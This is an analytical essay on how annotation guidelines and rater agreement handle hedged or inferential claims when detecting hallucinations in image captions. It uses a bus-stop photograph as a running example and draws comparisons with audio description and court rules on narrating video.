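For their August 2026 paper on SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images, Mickus and colleagues had raters mark the hallucinated words. They write in the main text that raters should not mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", because expressing uncertainty is "a desirable behavior". In the instructions, they tell raters to leave the uncertainty phrase unmarked but still judge whether the image supports the underlying claim.

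Raters can disagree about whether the sentence "she might be late for work" contains a hallucination. A rater who takes the main text to excuse hedged claims will mark nothing, while one who follows the instructions will ignore "might be", ask whether the photograph supports the claim that she is late for work, and highlight "late for work".

The two statements are consistent if "expressions of uncertainty" means only the words "might be". But then "She is late for work" would get the same highlight as the hedged version, so a model trained on these labels would gain nothing from hedging, which the researchers call desirable.

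Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), who ran a competition to detect the hallucinations in SHEEP, give an example in their *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*. A model wrote that a yellow "smiley face" on a protest banner was "potentially symbolizing positive values or demands". All three raters marked "smiley" and "positive", two marked "values or demands", and, as the instructions require, none marked "potentially". The model also wrote that mathematical symbols on a banner "might suggest a critical stance" towards the system. At least two raters marked the symbols as an error, but none marked the conclusion about a critical stance. They may have thought that a protest banner is bound to criticise something, or let the claim pass because of the "might".

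*Tone Matters*, a January 2026 study by Hong, Jiang and colleagues, treats hedges differently. The researchers showed three models 600 artificial images and asked for a detail that was missing or illegible, such as the name on a badge. Human raters counted an answer as non-hallucinatory if the model refused, acknowledged that the detail was missing or expressed "appropriate uncertainty". But GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, also scored the severity of each hallucination from 1 to 5 without seeing the image. Level 3 on that scale covers hedged guesses, which the researchers describe as "emerging hallucination".

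One model, asked to try to read an illegible watch, answered that glare had distorted the time "but it seems to read approximately 3:13". This answer expresses uncertainty but still gives a specific time that the model could not have read. A human rater who found the uncertainty appropriate would pass it, while the severity scale would probably put it at level 3. When the researchers worded the request more forcefully, the answer for the same image became "appears to be 3:13" and then "is 3:13", so the extra confidence can't have come from the picture.

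In *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition on text-only questions in Arabic, raters labelled an invented fact a hallucination if the model presented it as true, but labelled a wrong answer an error if the model showed hesitation (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026). Under this rule, "she might be late for work" would be an error, not a hallucination, if she were on time. These raters had verified answers to compare with, which caption raters usually don't have.

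At the strict end, *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) counts a caption's remark that some envelopes "are likely for mailing purposes" as a hallucination. Many raters would accept that claim even without the "likely".

### The trouble with "possibly"

The main argument for rewarding hedges is honesty. The annotators in *A Pipeline for Creative Visual Storytelling* could indicate their confidence when listing objects, and the researchers counted 28 expressions of uncertainty. Nobody asked the annotators how sure they were when they interpreted the scenes, but all of them indicated it anyway. The one who misinterpreted the suitcase called it "what may be a paper shredder". Readers could see from the hedge that they shouldn't rely on that detail, but they still learned that an object was there. If the annotator had been allowed to make only safe claims, they might have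 left the object out.

The argument against excusing every hedged claim is that "possibly" would make any guess safe. A model could write that the woman is possibly late for work, possibly because she quarrelled with her sister, and lose no marks.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training caption models, includes a safeguard against this. It multiplies the reward for a caption by

exp(−c × max(0, n − q)),

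where n is the number of ambiguous phrases, q is a free allowance that grows with the caption's length, and c sets how harsh the penalty is. If c were 0.2, a caption with three phrases over its allowance would keep about 55 per cent of its reward, and one with ten over would keep about 14 per cent. Occasional doubt therefore costs nothing, but constant hedging costs a lot. However, the formula counts hedges without checking whether they were justified. It even counts "a man or a woman" when both are equally plausible.

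### Does "probably" beat "possibly"?

A better test is whether the claims a writer marks "probably" are true more often than those marked "possibly". If 80 of 100 "probably" claims are true and only 30 of 100 "possibly" claims are, the choice of word helps readers judge how likely a claim is to be true, whereas it's no help if both figures are 50. If a model adds "possibly" to everything, readers can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones. A model could still do well on this test by writing "this is probably a street" under every picture of a street, so the comparison should use claims of a similar kind, such as claims about people's purposes.

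Ideally, each hedge would also convey the right probability to readers, which is called calibration. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) bases its choice of hedges on a review of what people take 35 expressions to mean, from "impossible" to "definite". Those meanings are averages, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that readers differ substantially in how they interpret hedges.

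The test is hard to run on captions because somebody has to find out what was true. In radiology, however, a patient often has a second scan that shows more. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports on matching CT scans, which are three-dimensional. They treated the hedges in the X-ray reports as predictions and the CT reports as the truth. They used a survey of radiologists to give each hedge a range of probabilities instead of one number.

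Findings that the radiologists described with phrases such as "possibly" were present more often than the wording implied, and "likely" findings were present less often. The real difference between them was therefore smaller than the words suggested. For example, if readers took the two words to mean 30 and 75 per cent, the true figures might be 40 and 65. Calibration also varied by condition and by radiologist, with some preferring "may" and others "likely". The CT reports are an imperfect standard, since they contain hedges too, and a language model extracted the findings from both sets of reports.

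Some of the clearest figures on hedging by models come from text. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40.2 per cent, so a hedge was some sign of error. But 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers had no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, we could use the wording to tell which was wrong about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models also rarely flagged their guesses when a question left out what it was about. A model that answered such a question had to choose a subject itself, and only 27 of 471 such answers first stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context.

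The evidence on vision-language models is less direct. *VisionTrap* (2025) asked models unanswerable questions about images and counted words in their explanations of their answers. "Is" appeared 2,033 times, compared with 222 for "suggests" and 123 for "likely", which the paper takes as a sign of overconfidence. The count is too crude to show this, because "is" also appears in hedged sentences such as "she is probably late". "Shows", which the paper also treats as a confident word, appeared only 142 times, less often than "suggests".

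Other studies measure confidence as a number. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 2,000 questions about images and got 55.6 per cent right. It assigned its answers an average probability of 0.999, and none was below 0.9. The paper notes that the short answers may partly explain these high probabilities. Still, hedges based on them would have been useless, because they would have marked nearly every answer as certain.

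*VL-Calibration* (2026) tries to fix overconfidence by training models to give one score for what they see and another for their reasoning. A model could then report high confidence that the woman is standing and low confidence that she is waiting for a bus. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether such scores depend on the observations and reasoning the model writes first. When parts of this text varied, the score for seeing barely changed in about 64 to 73 per cent of cases for an ordinary model, and in 70 to 79 per cent for one trained with VL-Calibration. A score like this could be right on average without showing a reader that a particular inference is weak.

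## Where guidelines draw the line

Guideline writers have to reduce these questions to a page or two of instructions for workers who may have about a minute per picture. Some guidelines list kinds of content to leave out. Others have raters check whether the picture supports each claim, but differ on what raters should do when they can't tell from the picture.

### Lists of banned content

The best-known instructions for caption writers come from *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), for which crowd workers wrote more than a million captions under seven rules. Under three of these rules, writers must not give people proper names, describe "what a person might say", or describe things that "might have happened in the future or past". The other four tell writers to cover the important parts of the scene, skip unimportant details, write at least eight words and not begin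 with "There is".

The three bans don't cover jobs, moods, family ties or reasons, so they would not have stopped most of the additions that van Miltenburg found in Flickr30K. "There is a bus stop", the safest of our five claims, breaks two of the seven rules because it starts with "There is" and is too short, while the ten-word "A woman at a bus stop is late for work" breaks none. The minimum length may encourage guessing. "A woman is waiting for a bus" is one word short, and a writer who has run out of things to describe can reach the minimum by adding "to work".

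Bans also exclude some claims that a picture strongly supports. A photograph of a tree lying across a road shows that the tree has fallen, but a ban on describing past events would exclude that claim. A caption writer for another dataset noted that Abraham Lincoln was on a five-dollar bill, which COCO's rule about names would have forbidden.

The ban on past and future events is hard to apply to actions, because most actions last longer than the moment a photograph records. In a sample caption from the COCO paper, a batter "readies to swing at the pitch", which is partly about what he will do next. "She is waiting for a bus" seems permitted, since it can be true even if the bus never comes. "She is on her way to work" could also be true even if she never gets there, but a strict reader might object that it predicts her arrival.

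The caption about Lincoln comes from VizWiz-Captions, a dataset of 39,181 photographs that blind people took with a phone app. Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, adapted the COCO design for this dataset after consulting accessibility experts. They told writers to describe everything that might be "important to a person who is blind". They also extended the ban on speculating about what people might be saying to include what people might be thinking.

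The wider ban on guessing at thoughts arguably covers claim 4, that the woman is on her way to work, because where she is going depends on what she intends. It doesn't cover claim 5, that she is late, even though that claim has less support, because she may be late without knowing it.

Stating a purpose was an improvement, but a general purpose doesn't tell a writer what a particular reader wants to know. For 84 per cent of the photographs, the photographer had also recorded a question, but the caption writers saw only the picture and the instructions. Gurari and colleagues searched the captions for the exact answers to these questions and found them in about a third of cases. The true share is probably higher, since the search missed answers that were worded differently. But someone who photographs a bus stop to find out which buses use it gets no help from a caption about a woman in the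 picture. Van Miltenburg welcomed the stated purpose but complained that the instructions still mostly told writers what not to say.

Some rules were also easier to enforce than others. A program rejected captions that were too short, ran to more than one sentence or began with a phrase such as "There is". It did not check for speculation, so the researchers could catch that only by reading the captions, and they read only some.

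### A test of support

In the SHEEP guideline, Mickus and colleagues gave raters a general rule and five examples to illustrate it. Raters must highlight anything inaccurate or "more specific than it should be", but not a "plausible visual inference".

| Claim | Highlight it when | Leave it when |
|---|---|---|
| This is a beach in Thailand. | It looks like any tropical beach. | No example |
| This is a street in Paris. | No example | The Eiffel Tower is in the background. |
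| The man is a teacher. | The image doesn't make this very clear. | He is standing in front of a class, for instance. |
| This restaurant serves Mexican food. | The image has no recognisable food and no other sign of it. | No example |
| He looks sad because he lost his job. | No example | His face and posture look sad, and there are clues such as a termination notice or a box of office belongings. |

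Raters may accept claims about a place, an occupation and even the reason for someone's sadness. Each accepted claim rests on a clue that we would seldom see if the claim were false. An Eiffel Tower behind a street suggests Paris because few streets elsewhere have one, although Las Vegas has a replica. Palm trees and white sand don't show whether a beach is in the Philippines or Thailand, because they are about equally common on beaches in both countries.

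However, the examples differ on how strong the clue has to be. For the teacher, the image must show his job "very clearly". For the restaurant, raters should highlight "Mexican" if there is no sign of it, which suggests that one clue, such as a sombrero on the wall, might be enough. The image of the man who lost his job contains several clues, but they support the job loss better than they support the word "because". The picture would look the same if he had also had bad news about his mother that morning. A rater who learned the standard from this example could become quite lenient about how much of a caption the image must support.

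"She is waiting for a bus" resembles the example of the teacher in front of a class. In both pictures, someone is in a place where most people have the same role, and is facing the way people in that role usually face, which is a reason to accept the claim. But a rater could say that the picture doesn't make it "very clear", because people meet friends at bus stops too. The word "plausible" doesn't settle this, since it has no stated threshold. A rater who takes it to mean "more likely than not" will accept a claim with a probability of 0.82, but one who wants to be right 19 times in 20 will reject it. On an ordinary reading of "plausible", raters might accept even "she is on her way to work", since the raters of the HL Dataset gave high scores to guesses about motives.

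As a compromise, another SHEEP instruction limits highlighting to the characters that would need editing or deleting to make the answer correct, so a rater could highlight "for a bus" and leave "she is waiting" unmarked.

The labels for highlighted text fit some claims badly. Raters choose "invention" for things or properties that aren't in the image, and "mischaracterization" for something in the image that the text describes incorrectly. If a caption says that a woman in the image is late, neither label clearly fits, because the picture doesn't show whether she is.

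Raters seem to have applied the test more strictly than the Paris example suggests. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, studied the labels while building a system to detect hallucinations in SHEEP. They found that raters had highlighted correct inferences about where a photograph was taken if these were hard to verify without the answer being literally shown. Part of the difficulty may be that one rater can recognise a city from its skyline when another can't, and the guideline doesn't specify whose knowledge counts.

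### The burden of proof

SHEEP raters should generally highlight a statement that adds a fact the image can't verify. Shi, Fu and colleagues (November 2026) instead instructed the annotators of their *HalluWord* dataset not to label a detail as hallucinated "merely because it is difficult to verify". The annotators were two models, which picked out the hallucinated words in about 92,000 answers that six other models had given to questions about images.

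Suppose a captioning model makes 100 claims that nobody can confirm or refute from the pictures, and 60 of them are true. Raters who follow SHEEP would highlight all 100, including the 60 true ones. Annotators who label only what they can show to be wrong would highlight none, so they would miss the 40 false ones. Those 40 may be the bigger problem for a reader who can't see the picture and has to act on the caption. Someone writing alt text for a holiday album may care more about losing the 60 true ones.

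The *HalluWord* annotators might not let claim 5 pass, because "difficult to verify" has two meanings. Counting 40 birds in a flock is difficult but possible, whereas nobody can tell from our photograph whether the woman is late. If the prompt refers only to the first kind of difficulty, it is just a warning against giving up too soon. Shi and colleagues say that their labels cover content that the visual evidence contradicts or doesn't support, which favours this reading. But in the prompt they ask annotators to look for factual errors and never mention unsupported content. All six worked examples are contradictions, such as "three chairs" in a picture of two.

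When the researchers tested models as hallucination detectors, they used a different prompt, which asks for content that contradicts the image or "adds unsupported details". A detector that follows it should pick out "late", even if the annotators had left the word unlabelled. This would lower the detector's score, which is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of hallucinated words that the detector finds, FP the number of other words that it picks out, and FN the number of hallucinated words that it misses. With 70 found, 30 wrongly picked out and 30 missed, F1 is 0.70. If the detector also picks out 20 unsupported words that the annotators had passed, F1 drops to 0.64, although the detector did what its prompt asked.

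Human reviewers might not notice the mismatch. They checked disputed words in the 17 per cent of answers where the two annotators' labels differed, and a separate sample of 300 answers. If both annotators accepted an unsupported claim, a human reviewer would probably never see it.

### A box for "unknown"

Saito and colleagues put the burden of proof on neither side, since raters for HalDec-Bench can mark a sentence "unknown". That label covers several kinds of problem, from tiny objects that a sharper photograph would identify to smells, which no photograph can record. Wind, another of their examples, falls in between, because a camera can't record it but can record a flag streaming from a pole. If a rater may judge the wind from a flag, it seems fair to use the way a woman looks up the road to judge that she is waiting. If wind is always "unknown", perhaps waiting should be too. The guideline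 could separate these cases with more labels. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had one label for interpretation and another for uncertainty.

Leaving the unknown sentences out of the results could also let a model add claims that the picture can't support, such as a smell or a person's errand, without raising its error rate. Suppose raters mark 70 of a model's sentences correct, 10 incorrect and 20 unknown. The error rate over the sentences that count is 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. If the unknown sentences counted as errors, it would be 30 per cent.

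Caption writers also disagree about when a picture is too unclear to describe. Writers for VizWiz-Captions could press a button to report that a picture's quality was too poor for them to recognise anything. All five of a picture's writers pressed it for 2.2 per cent of the pictures, and between one and four did for another 29.3 per cent. For one picture of a bottle, one writer mentioned Powerade, another mentioned Gatorade and a third said that the content was unrecognisable.

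### Five claims under five rules

The table applies each rule to the bus stop photograph. The COCO and VizWiz rules cover what writers may include in a caption, and the other three cover how raters or annotators should judge what a model has written.

| Claim | COCO | VizWiz | SHEEP | HalluWord | HalDec-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There is a bus stop. | Allowed, if reworded | Allowed, if reworded | Leave | Leave | Correct |
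| 2. A woman is standing at it. | Allowed | Allowed | Leave | Leave | Correct |
| 3. She is waiting for a bus. | Allowed | **No answer:** is this about her thoughts? | **No answer:** is this plausible enough? | Leave | **No answer:** correct or unknown? |
| 4. She is on her way to work. | **No answer:** is this about the future? | Probably banned | Highlight | **No answer:** unsupported, but no clear error | Unknown |
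| 5. She is late. | Allowed | Allowed | Highlight | **No answer:** unsupported, but no clear error | Unknown |

Only the first two claims get the same treatment everywhere. The weakest claim, that she is late, passes under both lists of banned content because nobody thought to ban it. A longer list could include it, but would still miss other unexpected guesses, such as that she has just quarrelled with her sister.

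Claim 3 causes trouble because the guidelines don't say what it means for an action to be visible. In one prompt, Saito and colleagues asked captioning models for elements that are "clearly visible and verifiable". This standard is easy to apply to a shelter, but only part of an action like waiting is visible. SHEEP gives examples of wrong actions, such as describing a dog as running when it is standing or lying down, but the dog's posture rules those actions out. Raters need more help when a posture fits several actions.

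### What describers tell blind audiences

Audio describers tell blind audiences what is happening on a screen or stage, speaking in the gaps between lines of dialogue. They were arguing about how far to interpret what they see long before anyone collected captions to train models. The American describer Joel Snyder, who has trained many others, teaches the rule "what you see is what you say". A describer who follows it says that a man is clenching his fist, not that he is furious, and leaves the audience to draw the conclusion.

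Critics answer that sighted viewers usually see at a glance that a man is furious, without working it out from his fist, so listing his features gives blind listeners a harder task. Someone who has never seen a face may learn little from "her eyebrows rise". There is also very little time, and a two-second pause has room for "She looks frightened" but not for a description of her eyes, mouth and hands.

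In "Audio Description Made to Measure" (2012), Iwona Mazur and Agnieszka Chmiel drew on accounts of the same short film from people in different countries. They proposed replacing the choice between objective and subjective description with a scale of interpretation. A describer could then name an emotion that nearly every viewer recognises and avoid one that viewers dispute.

Describing motives is also a problem, because "he hides the letter" includes a purpose that "he puts the letter under a book" leaves out. The describer has seen the whole film and may know from a later scene that the man is hiding the letter, though saying so too early could spoil the plot. Similarly, if an actor looks frightened, it is usually because the director wanted the audience to see fear. A person captioning a photograph of a stranger has no script or later scene to rely on. Even if the critics are right about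 films, captions of photographs may need a stricter rule.

Some blind readers may still want to hear about feelings in photographs. Van Miltenburg mentions a dataset by Spandana Gella and Margaret Mitchell, who interviewed potential users and then asked caption writers to cover emotional content. They had not released the dataset by 2020, so other researchers could not see how far the captions went beyond the pictures.

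### What a witness may say about a video

Courts face a similar question when a police officer describes a recording to a jury. In *State v. Quintin D. Watson* (2023), a bank robbery case, the lead detective narrated the bank's surveillance video at trial. Chief Justice Rabner, writing for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court, set limits on such testimony. A person who has only studied a recording may not give a running commentary on it, according to a law firm's summary, *NJ Supreme Court Limits First-Time In-Court Identifications*.

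A witness who has watched the recording carefully may point out details that jurors could miss, such as a distinctive shirt or a type of car that appears in different frames. But the witness must keep to factual description, leaving opinions on facts that the two sides reasonably dispute to the jury and inferences from other evidence to the lawyers' closing arguments. In one of the court's examples, a witness may say that the suspect opened a door with his elbow, if nobody reasonably disputes it, but not that he did so to avoid leaving fingerprints.

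The example separates an action from its purpose, as a caption guideline might, but the court's rule also depends on what the trial is about. Suppose the woman at our bus stop is accused of being the lookout for a bank robbery across the road. A detective could testify that she stood by the sign and looked up the street, but not that she was waiting for a bus, because the jury would have to decide that. In most other trials, nobody would object to the detective saying it.

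The New Jersey Supreme Court (2023) applied the same limits in a companion case, *State v. Allen*. It held that a detective could explain how he had used a surveillance video to guide his investigation, but should not have testified that the video showed the defendant turning and firing his weapon. The court found the error harmless because the other evidence was strong. Most caption guidelines would treat turning and firing as visible bodily movements. The court's line differs slightly from the one between seeing and inferring because it also protects the jury's right to decide what happened.

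This reason for restraint applies less well to captions. Jurors can watch the video and reject what the detective says, but a blind reader who gets only "a woman stands by a pole" can't look at the picture for the rest. But the blind reader also can't catch a wrong guess.

Courts can also spend longer on each case. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J. Caneiro* (2025), a Superior Court of New Jersey judge held a hearing over three days on a motion to admit narration. Writers of the VizWiz captions spent an average of 69 seconds on each one.

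### What a usable rule needs

With so little time, a caption writer or rater can't work out the purpose of the task and the right standard for every picture, so the guideline has to supply both. The purpose comes first because it affects how sure a writer ought to be. Suppose a true claim is worth b to the reader and a false one costs c. Adding a claim with probability p is worthwhile on average if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means that

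p > c / (b + c).

If a false claim does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 0.8. "She is waiting for a bus", at 0.82, just passes. If a false claim does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9 and the writer should claim less. "She is on her way to work", at 0.33, is worth including only if a false claim does less than half as much harm as a true one does good. That might suit a storytelling exercise, but a news agency probably wouldn't accept it. A threshold alone would allow "she is right-handed", so the rater should also be able to point to something in the picture that would probably be different if the claim were false.

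Raters can't calculate these probabilities for each caption, so most would learn the threshold from worked examples. They would learn more from examples close to the line than from clear cases such as the Eiffel Tower or a miscounted chair. A guideline could show a street with French signs and no landmark, which might be in Paris, Brussels or Montreal, or a man wearing a visitor's badge in front of a class. For actions, it could pair our photograph with one of the same woman at a stop on a street closed to private cars. Each example should come with a verdict and the reason for it.

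Raters will still meet claims they can't decide, and two boxes for these would be better than one. The first would be for details that a sharper picture could settle, such as the time of the next bus on the blurred timetable. The second would be for claims that even a sharper picture would leave open, such as "she is late". If researchers published the totals for both boxes, anyone comparing two models could see which model's captions contain more guesses.

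## How consistently raters apply the line

A guideline is of little use if raters who follow it disagree. Researchers have reported agreement coefficients for hallucination labels from about 0.3 to above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that range seems to come from differences in what they asked raters to judge, so a single figure is a poor measure of how well people can tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

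### Three raters, 20,000 answers

Some of the most detailed figures come from SHEEP. It contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, 18,400 of them written by five vision-language models. The answers are in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Mickus and colleagues recruited 12 raters for each language, mostly European university students, but one French rater dropped out. The raters practised on ten items, attended a briefing and could ask the researchers questions. Each then judged about 1,250 answers over a month, and three raters judged each answer independently.

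Half of the models' answers were a random sample. The researchers used a model to choose the other half, to get a wider range of hallucinations. For the remaining 1,600 answers, people wrote 400 with a deliberate mistake in each, and the researchers machine-translated these into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand.

The simplest question is whether an answer contains any hallucination. The researchers' coefficient sets chance agreement at one half when there are two possible verdicts. The coefficient was 0.41 for the random sample, so (Ao − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.41 and the observed agreement Ao is 0.705. Two raters therefore gave the same verdict on about 70 per cent of the answers.

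We can also use the pairwise agreement of 0.705 to work out how often all three raters agreed. If they are unanimous, all three pairs agree, and if they split two to one, only one pair does. If u is the share of unanimous verdicts, then u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.705, so u is about 0.56. One rater was outvoted on the other 44% of answers.

| Answers | Coefficient | Pairs of raters who agree | Unanimous verdicts |
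|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.41 | 70.5% | 56% |
| Picked out by a model | 0.46 | 73% | 60% |
| Written by people | 0.57 | 78.5% | 68% |
| Models' answers in French | 0.32 | 66% | 49% |
| Models' answers in Chinese | 0.50 | 75% | 63% |
| Answers by Qwen3-VL | 0.30 | 65% | 48% |
| Answers by Gemma 3 | 0.50 | 75% | 63% |

English (0.47) and Italian (0.46) came close to Chinese. Each language had its own raters, so the low French figure may be due to the 11 raters rather than the language. The comparison between models is more informative, because the same raters judged all five. Raters found Qwen3-VL's answers harder to agree on, perhaps because its mistakes were subtler.

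These figures cover every kind of hallucination, including miscounts and misread signs, so they don't measure how often raters disagree about inferences. The answers written by people suggest that much of the disagreement comes from raters missing mistakes. The writers had to include a mistake that a rater could find by looking at the picture, and they aimed for equal numbers of invented things, wrong descriptions, misread text and wrong counts. Some raters still found nothing to mark. If every one of these answers contained a mistake, and each rater independently had the same probability p of catching it, two raters would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.785 when p is about 0.88. On those assumptions, a typical rater missed about one planted mistake in eight.

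Raters agreed less about which words were at fault. The researchers divided the number of characters that both raters had highlighted by the number that at least one had. For the answers a model had picked out, this overlap averaged 0.42, or 0.31 if the two raters also had to choose the same type of hallucination. The overlap isn't corrected for chance, so it isn't on the same scale as the coefficients in the table.

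A low overlap can also exaggerate a disagreement. If one rater highlights "late for work" and another highlights only "late", they object to the same claim but share only 4 of 13 characters, an overlap of 0.31. In one French example, a model wrote that a black sheep was grazing, and all three raters called this an invention. One highlighted four stretches of the answer, another highlighted two long ones, and the third highlighted the whole answer. Saito and colleagues built HalDec-Bench around verdicts on whole sentences partly because they consider highlighting more subjective.

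### Why another dataset reports 0.82

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.822 for their dataset, MHaluBench. Three raters with graduate-level qualifications judged its 200 captions, 200 answers to questions about images and 220 images generated from text. With two labels, chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa is at least one half, so pairs of these raters must have agreed at least 91 per cent of the time.

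MHaluBench's raters had an easier question to answer than SHEEP's. MHaluBench counts only contradictions as hallucinations, so its raters could all accept "she is late" even if they disagreed about the evidence for it. SHEEP's raters have more to disagree about because they must decide whether the picture supports the claim.

MHaluBench's raters also judged smaller pieces of text, because ChatGPT had first split each answer into separate claims. Suppose each answer contains ten claims, and two raters disagree about 4 claims in 100, scattered at random. About 34 per cent of answers (1 − 0.96¹⁰) will then contain at least one disputed claim. If the rest of such an answer is sound, the raters will disagree about whether it contains a hallucination. They could therefore agree on 96 per cent of claims but only about two thirds of answers.

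The pictures and models differed too. The text in MHaluBench came from early models such as MiniGPT-4, which made many obvious mistakes, like getting the colour of an athlete's uniform wrong. SHEEP's questions came from two collections designed to be tricky. One includes questions with a false premise, and the other has pictures of three-legged cats and boats that serve as ambulances.

Agreement can be even higher when the task is narrower. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.958 for four people who labelled 100 items from a set of yes-or-no questions. Measuring how much each of these differences matters would require giving the same raters the same pictures under both sets of instructions.

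### Agreement on inferences

Few researchers report agreement on inferences separately. *Face2Text* (Gatt, Tanti and colleagues, 2018) does so for descriptions of faces written by volunteers. For one picture of a serious-looking man, one volunteer described his receding hairline and groomed moustache, another wrote that he was struggling with an administrative problem, and a third wrote only "criminal". Nine members of the research group then answered the same yes-or-no questions about a sample of the descriptions.

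| Question | Kappa for all nine people, 20 descriptions | Average kappa with one control rater, more descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the description garbage? | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Does it refer to the emotional state of the face? | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Does it include physical attributes? | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Does it contain inferred elements external to the image? | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The question about inference has the lowest agreement in both columns. When the group discussed the results, they found that some had treated a person's age as a physical attribute, because it shows in the face, and others as an inference from the face. They also disagreed about nationality.

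People can agree that the photograph fully justifies calling someone "middle-aged" but disagree about whether age is seen or inferred. A guideline under which raters judge how well the picture supports a claim, not whether the claim is an inference, would avoid this disagreement.

Twenty descriptions are too few for precise or stable figures, as the fall from 0.87 to 0.49 for emotion shows. One person apparently understood the emotion question very differently from the control rater, and agreement between the two was below chance, at −0.19. Without that person, the average rises to 0.60. Raters also judged only whether a description mentions an emotion, so two raters can agree that "unhappy face" mentions one and still disagree about whether the man looks unhappy.

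Do and colleagues found that moods were a common source of dispute when they relabelled claims about photographs as true, false or neutral. Before hiring workers, three of the researchers independently labelled 100 examples. All three agreed on 54, exactly two agreed on 45, and all three differed on one. On average, any two of them agreed 69 per cent of the time (54 plus a third of 45), although they ran the project and presumably knew the definitions well. They attributed the ambiguous cases to emotions read from a face ("sad woman"), personal taste ("the sign is ugly") and words with no agreed limit ("crowded").

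The closest agreement figure for claims about purpose comes from video. *WhyAct* (2021) had workers watch clips from lifestyle vlogs and choose the reasons for a given action. Their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.6. Most of the workers were highly confident in 890 of the 1,077 clips, so people can be sure of a motive that others don't see. People in vlogs also sometimes say why they are doing something. Raters of photographs don't have that help, so agreement about the woman at the bus stop might well be lower.

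### Five raters, five thresholds

Raters could disagree about her even if they judged the evidence in the same way. Suppose five raters assign the same support to every claim, but each accepts a claim only when its support exceeds that rater's threshold. The five thresholds are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The table uses the invented probabilities from the chain of claims about the bus stop.

| Claim | Support | Raters who accept it | Pairwise agreement |
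|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is standing at the stop. | 0.97 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| She is waiting for a bus. | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 |
| She is on her way to work. | 0.33 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| She is late. | 0.03 | 0 of 5 | 1 |

Four of the five raters accept "waiting for a bus" and the strictest rejects it, so six of the ten pairs of raters agree (0.6). Agreement is lowest, at 0.4, when support is between 0.5 and 0.8 and the raters split three to two.

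So raters disagree about reasonable guesses but not about the least supported claim, and they would agree very closely on a caption full of wild guesses.

The mix of claims can change the coefficient even if the raters stay the same. Suppose raters always agree on clear claims and agree 60% of the time on claims like "waiting for a bus". If 80 claims in 100 are clear, raw agreement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and with chance agreement fixed at one half, the coefficient is 0.84. If only 25 are clear, raw agreement is 0.70 and the coefficient is 0.40. These two coefficients are close to the figures for MHaluBench and SHEEP's random sample, respectively. It seems unlikely that three quarters of SHEEP's answers depend on a borderline inference, though, so mistakes that raters missed and answer length must account for some of its disagreement.

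A study of text supports the basic idea. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* sorts sentence pairs, most of them labelled by 100 people each, by possible reasons for the disagreement. The most common reason, which alone accounted for 29 per cent of cases in the first round, was that a conclusion was likely but not certain. In one example, a speaker says that something is absurd, and Sir James nods. When 100 people judged whether Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 said yes, 35 said that the text leaves it open, and 2 said no. Most of them probably thought that a nod usually means agreement but differed over whether "usually" was enough.

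But if raters differ only in their thresholds, as the model assumes, a rater who accepts "she is on her way to work" must also accept every claim with more support, including "she is waiting for a bus". If one rater accepted only the claim about work and another accepted only the claim about the bus, they couldn't both fit the model. SHEEP's data include an anonymous code for each rater, so researchers could look for such reversals among claims in the same answer.

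Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, ran a related test on text. They took 500 pairs of sentences from five datasets, one of them based on image captions, and asked 50 people per pair to rate how likely the second sentence was if the first was true, using a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They then rescaled each person's scores to have the same average and spread, which should remove most of the difference between generous and strict raters.

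If the remaining differences were just noise, the scores for each pair would cluster around one value. To check this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten scores per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. A single curve was enough for most pairs. But for 20 per cent of them, a second curve in the more flexible model carried more than a fifth of the total weight, and the extra curves tended to improve predictions of the held-back scores. For one such pair, raters were divided over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Hiring more raters for a pair like this would show the two groups more clearly but would not make them agree.

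In a second experiment, raters still split into two groups when they had more context, and their scores varied more. The variance was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 for full paragraphs. For example, most people thought that boating might or might not involve a picnic. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that it didn't, while a smaller group still thought it might. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because long texts are more tiring to judge.

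That is surprising, because missing context does seem to divide people. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examines how workers labelled the unstated link between two pieces of text, such as cause and effect, and attributes 31 per cent of the differing labels to inherent ambiguity. The workers saw only a sentence or two on either side and could imagine different contexts. Similarly, one rater may picture our bus stop on a Monday morning and another on a Saturday. A note that the photograph was taken on a Monday would settle the day, but raters might draw different inferences from it.

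### What would bring raters together

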